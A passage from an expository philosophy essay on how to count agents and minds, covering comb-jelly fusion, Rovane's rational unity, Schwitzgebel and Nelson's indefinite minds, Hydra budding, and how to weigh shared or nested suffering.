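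The problem with the rule is its abruptness. When the whole's score rises from 0.9 to 1.1, the halves still score 1.0. The left half keeps everything that made it a unit, but under the rule it no longer exists as one. A rise from 0.999 to 1.001 would have the same result. Tiny differences also decide close elections, but we hold elections because we need a decision, and the winner acts differently than the loser would have. The comb jellies might behave almost identically just below and just above the threshold.

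Swarms make the problem worse. If a swarm's score rose above that of every bee in it, and no other overlapping candidate scored higher, ten thousand bees would stop counting as agents at once, though each would go on inspecting trees and dancing as before. Anyone predicting what a particular scout would do next would still have to treat her as an agent.

### A commitment to act as one

In *The Bounds of Agency* (1998), the philosopher Carol Rovane argues instead that an agent exists where there is a commitment to rational unity. Such an agent is committed to considering everything it believes and wants when deciding what to do, and to resolving any conflicts it finds. She is writing about agents who can reason with one another, whom she calls persons.

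Suppose Ana and Ben open a café and agree to pool everything they know about it and run it by one set of priorities. If Ana orders flour when Ben knows that the storeroom is full, they have jointly made a mistake by the standard they agreed to. The same order would not be a mistake of this kind if they ran rival cafés, because neither would be trying to act on what both knew. Their commitment creates a standard that applies to them jointly, and on Rovane's view this can make them a single agent.

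By the same reasoning, one person could contain more than one agent. Suppose Ana keeps her life at the café completely separate from her life at home. She never asks whether her aims in one are compatible with her aims in the other, and sees no reason why they should be. Her body may then contain two agents, one of which may extend into Ben's body.

This is a different test from asking whether we can predict the café as one agent. Ana and Ben may be committed to acting as one but forget to tell each other things, in which case the café is an agent that often behaves inconsistently. Two rivals might copy each other so closely that we could predict them as a unit, though neither is committed to acting as one. Agents can also vanish without anyone dying. If Ana and Ben fall out and each starts looking after their own interests, the agent that ran the café no longer exists, even if the café stays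 open.

A comb jelly can't commit itself to anything, so there were no agents of the kind Rovane describes in the dish on either day. Rovane's account therefore leaves out the merger, and it leaves out cats and newborn babies for the same reason. It is more plausible as an account of one sophisticated kind of agent than of all agents.

Even for people, it isn't obvious who makes the commitment. If Ana and Ben made it, they were already agents, and either of them can presumably withdraw. A critic like Rupert would conclude that the café is just something two agents are doing together. A defender could answer that a commitment needn't begin with somebody's decision. Children gradually come to treat their beliefs and wishes as things they ought to reconcile, and no earlier agent inside the child decided to start. Ana and Ben's commitment might likewise consist in how they make decisions from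 day to day. But then it's harder to say when they have it, because people who work together usually try to reconcile some of their aims and leave others alone.

### No whole number

Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2023) argue in *Introspection in Group Minds, Disunities of Consciousness, and Indiscrete Persons* that a system may have no definite number of minds. Exclusion and rational unity, by contrast, both seem to let us count agents in whole numbers. Schwitzgebel and Nelson borrow an example from Ann Leckie's science fiction novel *Ancillary Justice*, in which a computer called Aleph orbits a planet and is in constant contact with 200 robots on the ground. If the robots only send pictures to Aleph, which does all the thinking, there is one mind. If the robots do all the thinking and Aleph only relays their messages, there are 200 minds.

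The interesting cases are in between. Suppose twenty robots look at a field of flowers. Sixteen of them judge that half the flowers are blue, and four judge that 70% are. Aleph might combine their judgements in proportion to their numbers:

(16/20 × 50%) + (4/20 × 70%) = 54%

Aleph then sends this figure back, and the robots adjust their own judgements. Decisions could work similarly. If a robot forms a plan of strength 3.4 to pick one flower, and Aleph sends it a plan of strength 2.6 to pick another, the robot picks the first. If the strengths were reversed, it would follow Aleph. We could describe all this as one mind deciding or as many minds consulting one another. Schwitzgebel and Nelson think neither description is definitely correct if the connections are fast and direct enough, but not too fast or direct.

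This means that "one" and "201" are both borderline answers, not that there are one and a half minds, or a hundred. It may still be definite that there is at least one mind.

In their main argument, Schwitzgebel and Nelson start with two separate minds and add connections, one at a time, until there is clearly only one mind. If the number of minds were always definite, some single connection would have to turn two into one. They accept that one connection might do this if it made the system suddenly work quite differently, as water changes when it freezes. But they see no reason why such a change should happen in every such system, or at exactly the point where two minds become one.

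Someone could instead say there is a sharp line, even though the system works almost identically on both sides. The number of minds might then jump from one to 201 without any robot noticing or reporting anything new. The exclusion rule can draw lines like this, so the objection applies to it too.

They also imagine a shared device that gives 200 robots the same 999,999 experiences, while each robot has one faint experience of its own, such as a barely visible circle at the edge of its vision. A switch turns the faint experiences off. If this leaves only one mind, then 199 minds have disappeared because each robot lost one faint experience. If there are still 200 minds, they all have exactly the same experiences from the same device, and it's hard to see what makes them 200.

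Schwitzgebel and Nelson's argument is about minds and persons. To apply it to agents, we have to assume that processes belong to one agent because of connections that come in degrees. That is plausible if these are the connections through which processes compete to control action, since they can be stronger or weaker. It is also easier to accept an indefinite number of agents than an indefinite number of minds. It's hard to imagine what it would be like if there were no definite number of subjects feeling a pain, but agents that feel nothing don't seem to raise a similar puzzle.

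There may have been no definite number of agents while the comb jellies were fusing, and perhaps not afterwards either. There are two different reasons for saying so. One is that the number depends on which connection we think matters. The pair had one connected gut, nearly synchronised contractions and two apical organs, so there is one agent if we count by guts and two if we count by apical organs. Each choice might still give a definite answer. The other reason is that the connection that matters might itself be partly formed, and only then would the number be indefinite in Schwitzgebel and Nelson's sense.

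The small freshwater animal *Hydra* does the reverse when it reproduces by budding. A bud grows out of the parent's side and separates within 60 to 70 hours. Sakib, Hofacker and colleagues (2026), in *In vivo replication of a fully functional nerve net in a clonally reproducing animal*, studied how buds gain control of their own mouths. A polyp normally opens its mouth when it detects glutathione, a chemical that signals food. The researchers exposed buds to glutathione at successive numbered stages of growth, with and without the parent's head.

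| Stage of the bud | Parent intact | Parent's head removed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 | Opens its mouth | No response |
| 5 | Opens its mouth | Some buds open their mouths |
| 6 | Opens its mouth | All buds open their mouths |

From stage 3, a bud opened its mouth when the researchers offered a shrimp only to the parent. At that point, the bud's mouth is almost a second mouth for the parent. By stage 6, the bud's mouth works without the parent's head, although the bud is still attached and one of its nerve networks still seems to be connected to the parent's.

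The results for stage 5 don't show that any bud was partly independent, because each one might have switched suddenly, some a little earlier than others. But different abilities develop at different times. The nerve cells in the foot that make a polyp's contractions uniform only start to appear at stage 5, long after the bud first opens its mouth. So even if the bud gained each ability in an instant, no single instant would stand out as the moment one animal became two.

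The view is least satisfying when we need a number. Schwitzgebel and Nelson ask how many people would die if somebody destroyed Aleph and the robots, and who is promising when one robot makes a promise. They think that if the number of minds is indefinite, so is the number of persons. That may be true, but a court sentencing the person responsible would still have to decide whether to count one killing or 201.

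### One pain and two sufferers

Moral questions like this arise even if nobody dies. The philosophers Luke Roelofs and Jeff Sebo ask how we should count a single pain if two minds could share it. On the subject-counting approach, we count the pain once for each mind that feels it, so it's twice as bad as the same pain in one mind. On the state-counting approach, there is only one pain, so we count it once.

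Krista and Tatiana Hogan are Canadian twins who are joined at the head and whose brains are connected. Krista likes ketchup and Tatiana doesn't, which their family discovered when Tatiana tried to scrape the taste off her tongue while Krista was eating it. The twins may share one experience of the taste, or Krista's eating may cause two separate experiences that match.

Our intuitions about sharing depend on how much the minds have in common. Suppose Ana and Ben share the sensations from one hand and nothing else, and somebody hits that hand with a hammer. Two people are in severe pain, and it would seem unfair to give them only one person's share of the painkillers, which favours counting subjects.

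Some philosophers think that an ordinary body contains a huge number of overlapping subjects. You would still be conscious if you lost one cell, so perhaps your body without that cell is already a conscious subject, and likewise for every other cell. A larger person would then contain more subjects than a smaller one. If we counted each subject's pain, hitting a large man's hand would be far worse than hitting a small woman's. That is absurd, which is a reason to count states of pain rather than the subjects that have them.

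Roelofs and Sebo recommend counting states, but argue that how bad a sensation is depends mostly on the rest of the mind it belongs to. The taste of ketchup isn't good or bad in itself, since it can please Krista and disgust Tatiana. Similarly, Ana and Ben may share the sensation from the hammer but each have their own fear, and their own worry about whether the hand will heal. We can illustrate this with invented numbers, in which Ana and Ben each suffer 10 units altogether:

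| | Shared suffering | Ana's own | Ben's own | Counting states | Counting subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little overlap | 2 | 8 | 8 | 18 | 20 |
| A lot of overlap | 8 | 2 | 2 | 12 | 20 |

When subjects share little, counting states gives nearly the same total as counting subjects. The totals would be equal if the shared sensation had no badness of its own. When subjects share nearly everything, counting states gives a total close to that for one person. Counting states can therefore match our intuitions about both the hammer and the overlapping bodies.

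The philosopher Javier-Castellanos objects that pains are bad only because they are bad for someone, so we should count sufferers rather than pains. Roelofs and Sebo can partly accept this, because on their view most of what makes a pain bad is its effect on the whole mind of someone who feels it. They find temporary mergers harder. Suppose two patients each need an agonising operation, and doctors could fuse their minds into one until it was over. If we count pains, the merger would halve the suffering, but each patient could still complain that she had to go through all of it. Roelofs and Sebo leave the case open.

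The exclusion rule avoids the puzzle of shared pain, because two minds would become one before they could share a pain. But it creates another puzzle, because if every unit had an equal moral claim, a rise in the whole's score from 0.9 to 1.1 would reduce two claims to one, even if there was just as much pain as before.

### Adding up minds inside minds

The welfare of nested minds is harder to add up than that of overlapping ones. Tomasik (2015), in *Fuzzy, Nested Minds Problematize Utilitarian Aggregation*, starts from utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise total welfare, which requires knowing whose welfare to include. He considers a thought experiment in which the people of China use telephones to do what the neurons in a brain do. If this produces a collective mind, we could count that mind as well as everyone in it.

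But if we left out one person whose calls hardly matter, the rest of China would still do nearly everything a mind requires, so perhaps it would be a second collective mind that overlaps almost completely with the first. The same is true whoever we leave out. The observable universe contains something like 10^80 atoms, so counting every group of them would be even more hopeless than counting every group of bees. Most of the groups would be ridiculous, such as half of one person's brain and half the brain of someone on the other side of the world.

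Tomasik tries several ways to shorten the list. Counting only the smallest minds would ignore the collective mind, whose experiences differ from those of the citizens, and counting only the largest would ignore the citizens, who still have feelings while they use the telephone. A more promising approach is to decide what kind of process each feeling involves and count only the smallest system that carries it out. That would exclude "my body plus the air in front of my forehead", because the air plays no part in the process. But we might need to describe an enormous number of processes, and if we described only a few, we could overlook feelings that matter.

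None of these solutions satisfies Tomasik. For now, he picks out the most obvious levels of organisation and the most obvious individuals at each level, weights them by how sentient they seem, and adds them up. He admits that the result depends on where we draw the lines. The problem is especially severe for him because he thinks every part of the universe is conscious to some degree. Someone who thought only animals were conscious would have far fewer candidates to consider, though she might still wonder about the two halves of a split brain.

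Tomasik, Roelofs and Sebo all discuss minds that can fare well or badly. To apply their arguments to agents, we must assume either that the agents have feelings, or that it matters whether an agent achieves its goals even if it feels nothing. Neither follows from the definition of an agent. Jokura's experiments show that fused comb jellies coordinate their movements, but they don't show that the jellies feel pain.

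If achieving goals matters in itself, nested agents could lead us to count the same success more than once. Suppose Ana and Ben both want Italian food and get it. That satisfies two people, but if the pair is also an agent, we might count three satisfied agents. If a friend joins them and every possible group counts as an agent, there are three people, three pairs and one trio, so one dinner satisfies seven agents. People could then increase their claim on everyone else by forming more groups.

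A version of state-counting avoids this. If the pair's desire for Italian food consists of Ana's and Ben's, there are only two desires to satisfy, however many agents have them. But some groups have goals that their members don't share. The court with three judges can be committed to finding a defendant liable even though two of them think he isn't. State-counting would count the court's goal as an extra one, and we would have to decide whether it matters to anyone that the court achieves it.
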